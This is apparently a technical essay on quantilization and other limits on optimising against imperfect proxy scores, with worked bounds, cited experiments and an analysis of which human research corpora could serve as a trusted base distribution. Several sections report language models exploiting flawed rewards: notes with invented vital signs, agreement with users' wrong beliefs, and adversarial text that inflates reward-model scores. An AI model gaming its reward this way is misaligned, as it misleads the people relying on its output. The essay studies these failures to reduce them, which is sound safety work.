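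The human data may explain the Hopper result. In the recorded plays, runs with more forward lean tended to go better, so selecting for lean selected good runs. The optimizer pushed lean so far beyond anything the players had done that the robot fell over. The quantilizer stayed within the range where the correlation held, so it benefited from selecting for lean. Quantilization is meant to work this way, though no theorem guaranteed that it would in this game.

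Video Pinball was a poor test of the guarantee. The proxy score showed no clear trend as *q* fell, so the networks trained on higher-scoring plays did not reliably score higher. The guarantee limits the harm from selecting high-scoring plays, which is of little use when selection doesn't improve the score. The shortage of data probably contributed, since 1% of 380 plays is about four. Carey also points out that his networks only approximated the quantilizers in the theorems, so the guarantees did not strictly apply to them.

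An earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* favored quantilization more clearly, but compared it with a weaker baseline. An agent moved around a grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The quantilizing agent collected about as much displayed reward as a standard reinforcement learning agent and much more true reward, though its results varied more from run to run. The best threshold depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer might not know. Because the experiment used no human demonstrations, it doesn't show whether selection beats imitation.

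### Later tests

Research on quantilizers themselves stayed mostly theoretical after 2019. In 2023, a group at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, set out to investigate variants of the algorithm, but spent most of its time on the foundations of agency and toy examples of Goodhart's law, according to the *AISC team report*. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

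Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recorded behaviour, have nevertheless tested something very close to Carey's method. They use it as a simple baseline under other names, such as "percentile behaviour cloning" in *Decision Transformer* (2021) and "filtered behavior cloning" in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). They normally judge the result by the same reward they used to pick the recordings, so these studies can show whether copying only the best examples improves performance, but not whether it amplifies harm that the reward doesn't measure.

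Copying only the best recordings does not reliably improve on copying all of them. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports tests in which a robot learned to reach, slide, lift, and pick up and place objects. On the first three tasks, copying the best 90% of recordings gave average scores of 0.90, 0.66 and 0.78, compared with 0.92, 0.68 and 0.82 for copying all of them. On the hardest task, picking and placing, the best half gave 0.72 and the full set 0.82. These differences are too small compared with the variation in scores to show that selection did harm, but it gave no visible benefit, even with a score that measured the right thing. Most of the recordings were already good, so there was little to gain from removing the rest.

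Selection also leaves less data to learn from. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) analyses this loss. A system that keeps the top 10% of 1,000 recordings learns from only 100, though the other 900 may contain useful information about how to act. A rival method trains a model on every recording, each labelled with the return it achieved, then gives the model a high return as its target. *Decision Transformer* compared a model of this kind with copying the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100% of the data, and the model beat all four versions in most of the Atari games tested.

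Imitation also avoids the difficulty of choosing *q*. *Decision Transformer* describes percentile cloning as unrealistic because the only way to find the best percentage is to try the resulting systems in the environment. An imprecise objective makes this problem worse, because the trials measure only the proxy score, not the true value. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI systems from exploiting their rewards, similarly says that designers using quantilization would find it hard to tune the quantile and set the right distribution. Imitation avoids only the first of these two problems, since it still needs the distribution.

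*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small numerical example to show that the effect of selecting by a proxy score depends on where the score is wrong. There are five possible outputs, and an ordinary draw has an average true value of 0.31. One proxy score overrates two poor outputs that are rare in the base. As selection by this score gets stronger, true value rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. Another proxy score makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and selecting by it lowers true value from the start. The example does not include a quantilizer, but one that used the second score, with *q* no larger than the common output's share of the base, would return that output every time, and imitation would do better.

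## The case for other limits on selection

Developers who want better answers from a language model usually treat its ordinary outputs as the base distribution and select among them with a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. They rarely use quantilization or rely on imitation alone. To avoid selecting too strongly, they cap the number of candidates, penalize drift from the base distribution, or lower the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar. These methods take fairly little compute, and developers can tune them on real data. Supporters see little reason to guard against Taylor's adversary when they can measure how a particular reward model fails.

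### Best-of-N

Best-of-N can return an output *x* only if *x* is among its *N* draws. Each draw has probability *γ*(*x*) of being *x*, so the chance of returning *x* is at most *N* × *γ*(*x*). The density ratio therefore never exceeds *N*, and the expected hidden cost never exceeds *N* × *k*. Best-of-10 has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer.

For that bound, best-of-10 scores lower than a 0.1-quantilizer. On average, its output is at the 0.909 quantile of the base's scores (*N*/(*N* + 1) in general), compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer. The difference arises because 35% of the time, none of the ten draws is in the top tenth of the base. In the example of 1,000 reports with *k* = 1, the best guarantee from best-of-N is 81 units, at *N* = 9, compared with 86 for the best quantilizer.

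As *N* grows, the result depends on a smaller fraction of outputs at the top of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that at *N* = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from above the 99th percentile. If the score is wrong only in the top fraction *δ*, the damage is barely noticeable until *N* reaches about 1/*δ*. Good results at *N* = 10 therefore provide almost no information about the top thousandth of outputs, which best-of-1,000 relies on.

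Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* why performance falls when *N* is too large. They let *ε* be the typical gap between proxy score and true value on base outputs (the root mean squared error). Their bound on the loss has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, because more draws make the batch likelier to contain an excellent output. The other grows as √*N* × *ε*, because a density ratio of *N* can multiply the average squared error by *N*. With the best choice of *N*, the loss is proportional to *ε* to the power 2/3, and they prove that best-of-N can do no better in some problems. Other methods can achieve a loss proportional to *ε* itself. Ignoring constants, if *ε* is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for these other methods.

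The obvious remedy is to find the best *N* and stop there. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-N, expected true value has at most one turning point as *N* grows. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the "hacking threshold". The proxy score keeps rising beyond it. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, locates the peak using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

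They tested this on 60,000 responses that Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, wrote to a single summarization prompt. They made the proxy score correct except in its top 5%, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. From about *N* = 50, a tuned "soft" best-of-N, which chooses among the candidates at random but favours high scores, achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward, and applied them to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where a small reward model's higher scores meant lower true reward across the whole range, the best setting was no selection, which is imitation.

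Tuning *N* works if someone can supply true scores. True scores are scarce for research reports, and a calibration sample of a few hundred reports will usually contain no example of a flaw that occurs once in 10,000. The *N* that works best on the sample may therefore be too large once the flaw is taken into account.

How often best-of-N goes wrong depends on the errors. According to Gui and colleagues, if the errors follow a normal distribution and don't depend on true value, a larger *N* keeps helping. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the true value of the selected output eventually falls back to the base average as *N* grows. If errors vary most among the worst outputs, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than a random draw. Research could plausibly resemble this last case, since a weak paper may impress one panel and appal another.

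Gui and colleagues found few failures of this kind on public datasets of model answers, all of them in code generation. But these datasets had only 32 responses per prompt, too few to expose a rare flaw. In a separate test with 256 answers per maths problem, they hid the question from one reward model. This lowered its best *N* from 64 to 4, and by *N* = 256 the share of correct answers had fallen six percentage points from its peak.

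### KL and chi-squared penalties

Developers can also limit how far the whole distribution of outputs moves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they usually train a model to maximize its reward minus a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. Ideally, the trained model's probability for each output is the original probability multiplied by exp(reward/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

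KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, so limiting it does not limit the maximum ratio. Huang and colleagues prefer a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average density ratio. Under this penalty, the ideal density ratio is linear in an output's score, equal to (score − *λ*)/*β* above a cutoff *λ* and zero below it. Suppose almost every output scores 0, one very rare output scores 10, and *β* = 1. The KL rule multiplies the rare output's probability by about 22,000, while the chi-squared rule multiplies it by 11.

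A 0.1-quantilizer has a maximum density ratio of 10, an average density ratio of 10 and a KL divergence of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). The table shows what a rule could do if only one of these limits applied, for a flaw that occurs in one base output in a million.

| Limit | Highest possible chance of returning the flaw |
|---|---|
| Density ratio never above 10 (0.1-quantilizer, best-of-10) | 0.001% |
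| Average density ratio at most 10 (chi-squared) | 0.3% |
| KL divergence at most 2.3 | 20% |

These worst cases occur only if the flaw raises the score enough. The chi-squared rule also has a maximum density ratio, roughly the highest possible score divided by *β*, so Taylor's bound applies to it with this ratio in place of 1/*q*. Its average score is slightly lower than that of a quantilizer with the same maximum ratio. If scores are evenly spread and each rule's maximum density ratio is 10, the average quantile is 0.95 for the quantilizer, 0.933 for the chi-squared rule, 0.909 for best-of-10 and 0.900 for the KL rule.

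Reinforcement learning can end with a model that always gives the same answer, so its density ratio has no upper limit. If that answer has a base probability of one in a million, the ratio is a million but the KL divergence is only about 14 nats, so a weak KL penalty may not prevent this collapse. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the related result that the impact of a wrong proxy grows exponentially as developers relax the KL penalty.

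*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is close to zero, if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose one in ten million of the base model's outputs has a score inflated by a million points. A model that returns such outputs once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average score by 100 points at a KL divergence below 0.001, but does no better on true value. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the same penalty works well, and relaxing it can raise true value without limit.

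Heavy tails would also be a problem for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a random draw from all outputs above a score threshold, which is what a quantilizer returns. The average true value of such a draw falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. The 1/*q* bound still holds at any fixed *q*, but lowering *q* eventually gives no improvement over the base average.

This may not be a pressing problem for today's scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. If a model had used the best adversarial text they found 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of 13, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. A panel that scores reports from 0 to 100 also cannot give a million-point score, but a report that scores 90 can still do enormous harm, far more than 90 points' worth.

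InferenceTimePessimism, Huang and colleagues' algorithm, applies the chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. It draws *N* outputs, uses their scores to estimate the cutoff *λ*, and then goes through the draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one. The penalty *β* sets how far selection can go, and *N* only determines how closely the result matches the ideal rule. Unlike in best-of-N, extra draws therefore don't weaken the guarantee.

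In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of InferenceTimePessimism over best-of-N depended on the reward model. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer grade-school maths questions with up to 8,192 draws per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because they reported results for its best *β* but did not tune *N* for best-of-N.

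*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) interpolates between the exponential and linear rules for each prompt, selecting more cautiously when many candidates score close to the maximum. The method doesn't need true scores, but the spread of proxy scores can't show whether the top scores are right, which is usually the harder question in research.

### Pessimistic scoring and better labels

A penalty on the whole distribution treats every unusual output alike, whether it is a trick or a good idea. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and adjust the score of each output instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are worse for responses unlike those in its training data, so they subtract the prediction error from each response's score. They then apply best-of-N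 as usual.

They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three reasoning benchmarks with up to 512 draws. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any *N*, followed by the accuracy at *N* = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model minus unfamiliarity | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
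| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, Yu and colleagues got their best results by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response. This supports the advocates of imitation, since choosing a typical response works better than selecting by the reward model's scores when those scores are poor enough.

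Pessimistic scoring does not tighten the worst-case bound, which remains *N* × *k*. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-N only in a simplified linear setting. The method helps when scoring errors occur on unusual text. In one of their examples, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer in the wrong format. The method would miss the ten flawed reports among the 1,000, because they read like ordinary research, and it might screen out an unorthodox but correct report.

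*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) proposes repairing the score before anyone optimizes it. Experts can label only a few outputs, and they usually label ordinary draws from the base, which seldom include the rare outputs that the score overrates. The paper's alternative, "envelope sampling", has experts label the kind of outputs that optimization would find. It starts from the distribution that a model would have after training against the faulty score, and shifts some weight towards that distribution's less likely outputs.

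In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an AI judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, so another model rewrote its instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Before training, 1.6% of notes had at least three invented vital signs. After training, the figure was 19.8% when the eight labelled notes were ordinary samples and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger AI model supplied the "expert" labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well physicians' labels would work.

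A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief and the judge rewarded agreement. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels, the error rate fell to 2.1% when the labels came from envelope sampling, but stayed above 33% when they came from ordinary draws. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

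Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward is close to the judge's score, which they acknowledge is usually impossible to verify. Their idea still applies to quantilization. If all ten flawed reports are in the top 100, retesting 30 reports from the top 100 on fresh questions will find three flawed ones on average, while retesting 30 from the whole base will probably find none.

### A quantilizer under another name

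Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, start from best-of-N and arrive at the quantilizer. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected output is truly better than a fresh draw from the base, with a tie counting as half. They measure the scorer by its pairwise error *ε*, how often the proxy score and the true value disagree about which of two base outputs is better. Developers can estimate *ε* by asking experts to compare pairs, without having to put a number on any output's true value.

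They compare each selection rule with a target, an ideal rule that the developers would like to match. The coverage term *E* is the part of the target's probability that lies above *M* times the base probability:

*E* = Σ max(0, target(*x*) − *M* × *γ*(*x*))

If the target draws only from the truly best 2% of the base, its density ratio there is 50. The coverage term is then zero at *M* = 50 but 0.8 at *M* = 10, where the capped rule can match only a fifth of the target's probability.

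Their regularized best-of-N maximizes the expected proxy score, which runs from 0 to *R*, minus *R* times the rule's excess probability over the cap *M*. The solution is a random draw from the top 1/*M* of the base, which is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*. Exceeding the cap never improves the objective, because moving the excess probability elsewhere lowers the score by at most *R* per unit and lowers the penalty by *R*. The problem is then to maximize the expected score under a cap on the density ratio, which Taylor's quantilizer solves.

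To approximate this rule, they draw *N* outputs and return a random one from the top *N*/*M*, rounded up. They show that this procedure's win rate, measured by the proxy score, is within 1/*N* of the exact quantilizer's. They also state that the two distributions are within 1/*N* in total variation distance, which can't be right in general. When *N* = *M* = 10, for example, the procedure is best-of-10, which returns an output from outside the top tenth 35% of the time, while the quantilizer never does.

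The cost bound still holds despite this slip. Each draw has at most an *M*/*N* chance of being returned, and *x* appears *N* × *γ*(*x*) times on average, so the density ratio is at most *M* for any number of draws. With *M* = 10, the bound is 10 × *k* in every row below.

| Draws | Output returned | Average quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The best one | 0.909 |
| 100 | A random one of the top 10 | 0.946 |
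| 1,000 | A random one of the top 100 | 0.950 |

Best-of-N is therefore the approximation to a quantilizer that takes the least compute, and a team that can draw more samples gets a higher score at no extra risk.

Their main theorem says that the win rate falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

*M* × *ε* + *E* + 1/*N*

The first term has the same form as *k*/*q*, with the pairwise error in place of the base cost. Raising *M* increases this term but reduces the coverage term. For the target that draws from the best 2%, with *ε* = 0.001 and *M* = 50, the shortfall is about 0.05 plus 1/*N*, up to the constant. A matching lower bound shows that no method working from samples and scores can do much better in every problem. Well-tuned best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound, but extra draws eventually make it worse. The chi-squared rule can do arbitrarily worse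 on this measure.

Taylor's guarantee requires an upper limit on the average hidden cost of ordinary work, and Sriraman and Block's requires a scorer that ranks ordinary outputs correctly most of the time. Neither requires anyone to know the cost function. A research group can check the second assumption more easily, at least where experts can tell which of two reports is better.

### Win rate or expected cost

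Win rate measures how often an output is worse than an ordinary one, but not how much worse. Suppose the ten flawed reports have the ten highest scores. The pairwise error is then about 2%, because the score misranks every pair in which exactly one report is flawed. A 0.1-quantilizer has a win rate of 86%, compared with 50% for imitation, even though it returns a flawed report 10% of the time.

If the hidden harm from each flawed report rises from 100 units to 1,000, the pairwise error and the win rate stay the same, because a flawed report was already worse than every sound one. But the quantilizer's expected true value falls from 85 to −5, while imitation's falls only from 49 to 40. Sriraman and Block note that earlier results against best-of-N relied on rare outputs that have large effects on expected reward but barely affect win rate. They also prove that a small pairwise error does not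 guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

Win rate suits a laboratory that produces hundreds of routine reports and checks each one before building on it, since a bad report then wastes only a little time. It is a poor measure for a safety argument that decides whether a company releases a model, because one severe error could outweigh the benefit of many slightly better arguments. In that case, the team needs a limit on expected harm or on the probability of a severe flaw.

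A quantilizer can be the best choice for both win rate and expected true value, but the best *q* may differ. When the penalty for a flawed report is 100 units, *q* = 0.14 is about the best for both. When the penalty is 1,000, the best *q* for win rate is still 0.14, but the best for expected true value rises to about 0.45. A team that kept *q* at 0.14 because the win rate looked good would get an expected true value of 22 units instead of 55.

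## Which human research outputs could form the base distribution

All the guarantees so far depend on a base distribution that the team has reason to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it. But it leaves open where "trusted" distributions come from and how to estimate their expected error. MIRI warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on how its designers specify the base.

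For research, a base should pass four tests:

1. Coverage: its support contains useful answers, and they are common enough for a moderate *q* to reach them.
2. Base cost: flawed outputs are rare, and the team has evidence that they are.
3. Sampling: the team can draw outputs for a question that nobody has answered yet.
4. Human origin: people still produce the outputs, because the argument for quantilization relies on human habits.

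### Published papers

Published papers are cheap to collect and cover previously studied questions well. But authors and reviewers both tend to favour positive findings when choosing what to submit and accept. The SCORE project examined every outcome in a sample of 200 papers from the social and behavioural sciences, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that about 90% of the claims were statistically significant. A base distribution of published papers would therefore give little weight to null results, even when a null result is the useful answer, such as when a new training method has no effect.

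Review also changes which flaws remain in the base. Suppose researchers write 1,000 reports, 80 with a flaw that reviewers can see and 20 with a flaw they can't. The reviewers reject the 80 and also reject 420 of the 900 sound reports as too narrow or unexciting. The 500 published reports include all 20 with hidden flaws. Review has cut the share of flawed reports from 10% to 4%, but it has raised the share with hidden flaws from 2% to 4%. If similar reviewers supply the proxy score, they won't mark down these 20 reports for their flaws.

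Publication here already selects among reports, making each published report twice as likely as it was among all attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer can then raise its probability by a further factor of ten. The density ratio relative to everything the researchers wrote is therefore up to 20, and the quantilizer may return a report with a hidden flaw up to 40% of the time.

### Misconduct and replication figures

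To apply the *p*/*q* rule, a team needs an estimate of *p*, the fraction of the base that is flawed. For fabricated data, a common estimate is 2%. It comes from a meta-analysis by Fanelli, cited in *Fifty years of research on questionable research practises in science*, in which 1.97% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results at least once. If 2% of reports were fabricated, a 0.1-quantilizer could return a fabricated one up to 20% of the time, and the rule would give no protection at *q* = 0.02 or below.

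*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a higher rate among 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands. The survey's misconduct questions used randomized response, which adds chance to each answer so that nobody can tell what a particular respondent did. In the previous three years, an estimated 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it.

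These figures are shares of researchers, but setting up a quantilizer requires shares of reports. If everyone wrote ten reports in those three years and each fabricator faked only one, 0.43% of reports would be fabricated. The figures may understate misconduct, because some people will hide it even in an anonymous survey. Also, only 21% of researchers responded at the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a response rate.

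Honest work can also be wrong. SCORE researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, mostly with enough data to detect an effect of the original size. They got a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers and in the opposite direction for 9.7%. According to The New York Times (2026), earlier projects matched the original result for 39% of 100 psychology papers and for fewer than half of 50 cancer experiments.

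The table puts these figures into the *p*/*q* rule.

| Flaw | Share of base (*p*) | Limit at *q* = 0.5 | Limit at *q* = 0.1 | Limit at *q* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, if each Dutch fabricator faked one report in ten | 0.43% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 22% |
| Fabrication, if 2% of reports are fabricated | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| Fabrication, if each Dutch fabricator faked every report | 4.3% | 8.6% | 43% | 100% |
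| Opposite result on replication | 9.7% | 19% | 97% | 100% |
| No successful replication | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row overstates the problem, because a failed replication does not prove that the original claim was wrong. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, show that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether the claim was right. When they pooled the two studies in each SCORE pair, they found evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method. But even if only a fifth of claims described effects that do not exist, a 0.2-quantilizer could return such a claim every time.

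Milder faults are too common for the *p*/*q* rule to be useful. In the Dutch survey, 51% of researchers said they frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices, such as leaving a study's limitations out of the paper. In *Questionable Research Practices*, Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues (2026) pooled 20 surveys and found that omissions, such as dropped analyses and selective citation, were the most common practices, while outright misconduct was among the rarest. They suggest that many of the common practices do little harm and that some are justified in context.

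The bound on expected cost, *k*/*q*, is more informative for frequent faults of limited size. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all reports score 5 units more than they deserve, so *k* = 2.5. The best *q* is then about 0.22, which guarantees an expected true value of about 78 units. If half of the reports instead score 40 units too high because their main claim is false, *k* is 20. The best *q* is then about 0.63 and guarantees only about 37 units, not much more than the 30 from imitation.

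The real loss could come close to these limits if reviewers reward striking results. In SCORE, the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Chance overestimates are especially common among the largest reported effects, so a score that favours large effects also favours overestimates.

### The same text in the hands of an AI system

All these figures describe papers that people wrote and other people read. Taylor's proof uses the same cost function for the base distribution and the selected output, so *k* has to be the cost of a text when an AI system produces it and acts on it. That cost can be much higher than when a human researcher writes the same text.

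When honest researchers write that they trained ten models and measured their error rates, the sentence is true because they did the work. An AI system that draws a similar paper for a new question without running any experiments has invented its data, even if the text is exactly what a careful researcher would have written and the density ratio is 1. For experimental research, the base distribution therefore has to consist of plans, code and methods of analysis, and the results have to come from real experiments.

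Plans can also become more dangerous when an AI agent carries them out. If a human plan says "collect as much data as possible", the people who carry it out will understand that they should stop when the budget runs out or a website's owner objects, but an AI agent might not. If hidden flaws do 20 times as much harm when an AI system acts on them, the expected harm under the base distribution rises from 1 unit to 20, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer rises from 10 units to 200.

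Copying one report to many teams adds a risk that separate human reports don't have. Suppose 1,000 teams each need a report and a tenth of the quantilizer's outputs are flawed. With separate draws, about 100 teams get a flawed report, and they may notice that it disagrees with everyone else's. If a developer sends a single draw to all 1,000 teams, there is a 10% chance that they all rely on the same flawed report and have nothing to compare it with. The expected number of teams that receive a flawed report is 100 either way, but an estimate of *k* from independent human reports leaves out any extra harm from everyone making the same mistake together, such as every developer adopting the same faulty safety test.

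### AI-written text in the research record

Recent papers are also less likely to be entirely human work. Abrishami (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*) found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

Researchers probably underreport their use of AI. Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* cites an estimate that 9% to 16% of papers at computer science venues in 2023 and 2024 involved AI, while fewer than 3% contained a disclosure. Even disclosed use can be laborious to count. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened every new submission in two subject categories over five days in September to find out what mathematicians were declaring.

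The number of papers has grown as well. arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, physics and computer science, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1 it began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap and explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

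A quantilizer's base distribution weights each kind of output by how often it occurs. If one author uses AI to write 20 papers while a colleague writes one, a random draw is 20 times as likely to reflect the first author's habits. A team could correct for this by choosing an author at random and then choosing one of that author's papers.

Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, argues that AI-assisted work is still human science because people choose the questions. That is a reasonable view of authorship, and AI assistance might even lower the base cost by catching mistakes. But the old surveys can't tell us the new base cost, because SCORE's papers end in 2018 and Gopalakrishna and colleagues published their results in early 2022. If training on human approval hides errors from reviewers, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, AI-written passages have been selected for hidden flaws before they enter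 the base, and nobody knows how strongly.

### Papers from before 2023

A team could avoid most AI-written text by using only papers from before 2023, when few researchers wrote with language models. Researchers have also had years to find mistakes in these papers, so a team can remove the retracted ones and use replication projects to estimate the harm from errors in the rest.

A corpus of old papers is difficult to sample from when the task is new, because no paper from 2022 evaluates a training method invented in 2026. A team can train a model on the old papers and ask it what researchers of that period would have written about the new method, but the model's answers are then extrapolations, including any errors it makes, and not samples from the corpus.

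An old corpus also has worse coverage. A faithful model of physicists in 1880 would explain light with the aether, and ranking its reports by score would mostly find the best defences of it. An old corpus is more useful where the question is old, such as a long-standing problem in combinatorics, or where the team wants to reproduce general habits, such as keeping some test questions hidden until the end. It is least useful for research on current AI systems, which did not exist when people wrote the papers.

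### Drafts and failed attempts

Recording everything researchers try would include the null results missing from published papers. In the Dutch survey, 17.5% of researchers said they frequently failed to submit valid negative studies, which made this the most common questionable practice.

Including bad drafts raises the base cost less than one might expect, because a draft that is obviously poor and gets a low score has a hidden cost of zero. In the example with 1,000 attempts, 2% of all reports written have a hidden flaw, compared with 4% of those that reviewers publish.

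Recording every attempt lets the team know how much selection has taken place, whereas a team that starts from journals does not know this. It does not give a better bound for the same quality of output, however. Suppose journals publish the higher-scoring half of 1,000 attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer on the 500 published reports and a 0.05-quantilizer on all 1,000 attempts keep the same 50 reports, and the limit on hidden flaws is 40% in both cases.

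Some abandoned work should be kept out of the base distribution. A researcher may drop a report because she realises she tuned her method on the test questions, even though the report looks finished and would score well. A complete archive would put the report back into the base distribution unless it also recorded why she dropped it. Few such archives exist, and 14.5% of the Dutch researchers said they frequently kept inadequate notes of the research process. A laboratory that starts keeping full records now will also record work done with AI.

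### Named and supervised researchers

A team could instead commission reports on the questions it cares about from researchers it knows, and forbid them to use AI. This solves the problems of sampling and human origin. The team can also rerun the analyses, which gives much better evidence about base cost than reading finished papers does.

Choosing conscientious people would probably help, but not by much. In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) surveyed 3,050 researchers and found only weak associations. Questionable practices were less common among researchers who were more committed to scepticism about scientific claims (a coefficient of −0.15) and those who were more conscientious (−0.07), and more common among those who felt pressure to publish (0.12). Supervision looks more promising. In a Dutch survey, Gopalakrishna and colleagues found less misconduct among researchers who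 thought reviewers were likely to detect it (an odds ratio of 0.62). Neither survey can show cause and effect. A team also can't assume that ordinary academic supervision is enough, because 17% of associate and full professors in the Dutch survey admitted that they frequently supervised junior colleagues too little.

The main obstacle is the amount of work. Best-of-10 needs ten reports on every question, and a close approximation to a 0.1-quantilizer needs about 100. If each report takes a week, answering one question with the quantilizer approximation requires about 100 weeks of skilled labour, and the team discards all but one of the reports.

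The base is easier to check. Twenty researchers who each write one report a week produce about 1,000 in a year. If an audit of all of them found no problems, the risk at *q* = 0.1 would be at most about 3%. This bound holds only if the reports are independent. If all 20 researchers learned the same mistaken assumption in graduate school, and the auditors learned it too, auditing 1,000 reports would be no more likely to reveal the mistake than auditing one.

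There may also be too little variety to select from. A competent researcher who answers the same question twice will usually give nearly the same answer, so the best tenth of her possible reports may be hardly better than the average. The team can get more variation by asking different people, or by changing the background reading or the order of the options, but some of these changes will make the work worse. Commissioned reports are more likely to serve as training data for a model, or as a standard to check it against, than as a base distribution to sample from directly.

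### Single research steps

Smaller units of work are much easier to collect. Choosing the next experiment or stating a useful lemma (an intermediate result in a proof) may take an hour, and one project contains hundreds of such decisions. Smaller units can also improve coverage, since a series of ordinary steps may lead to a result that no researcher would have written down all at once. Using single steps also avoids invented data, because the system draws an experiment from the base distribution and then has to run it.

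Lemmas are an especially good case because Lean can check a proof no matter who wrote it. The human base is then needed only for what Lean can't check, such as whether the lemma is worth proving and whether its formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

An experiment may be flawed even if no single step is flawed on its own. The ten flawed reports in the running example came from tuning a method on the test questions. Looking at a result, changing a setting and running a test again are all normal steps. A reviewer who sees them one at a time would give each a hidden cost of zero, so the estimate of *k* would be zero even though the process produces worthless reports.

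The team can fix this by defining each output as a step together with everything before it. A second run of the test then counts as flawed if the researchers used the first run to tune the method. But the reviewer now has to read the whole history to judge one step, so reviewing individual steps saves much less work. Density ratios also multiply across steps, so a mild *q* at each step can amount to very strong selection over a whole project.

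### A language model prompted to be a good researcher

A language model can produce a thousand reports on a new question overnight, which makes sampling easy. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn proposes defining the base for a task as the distribution of actions that a good human would take when attempting it. A developer would train a model on human text, then prompt it with text saying that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task and is about to describe how.

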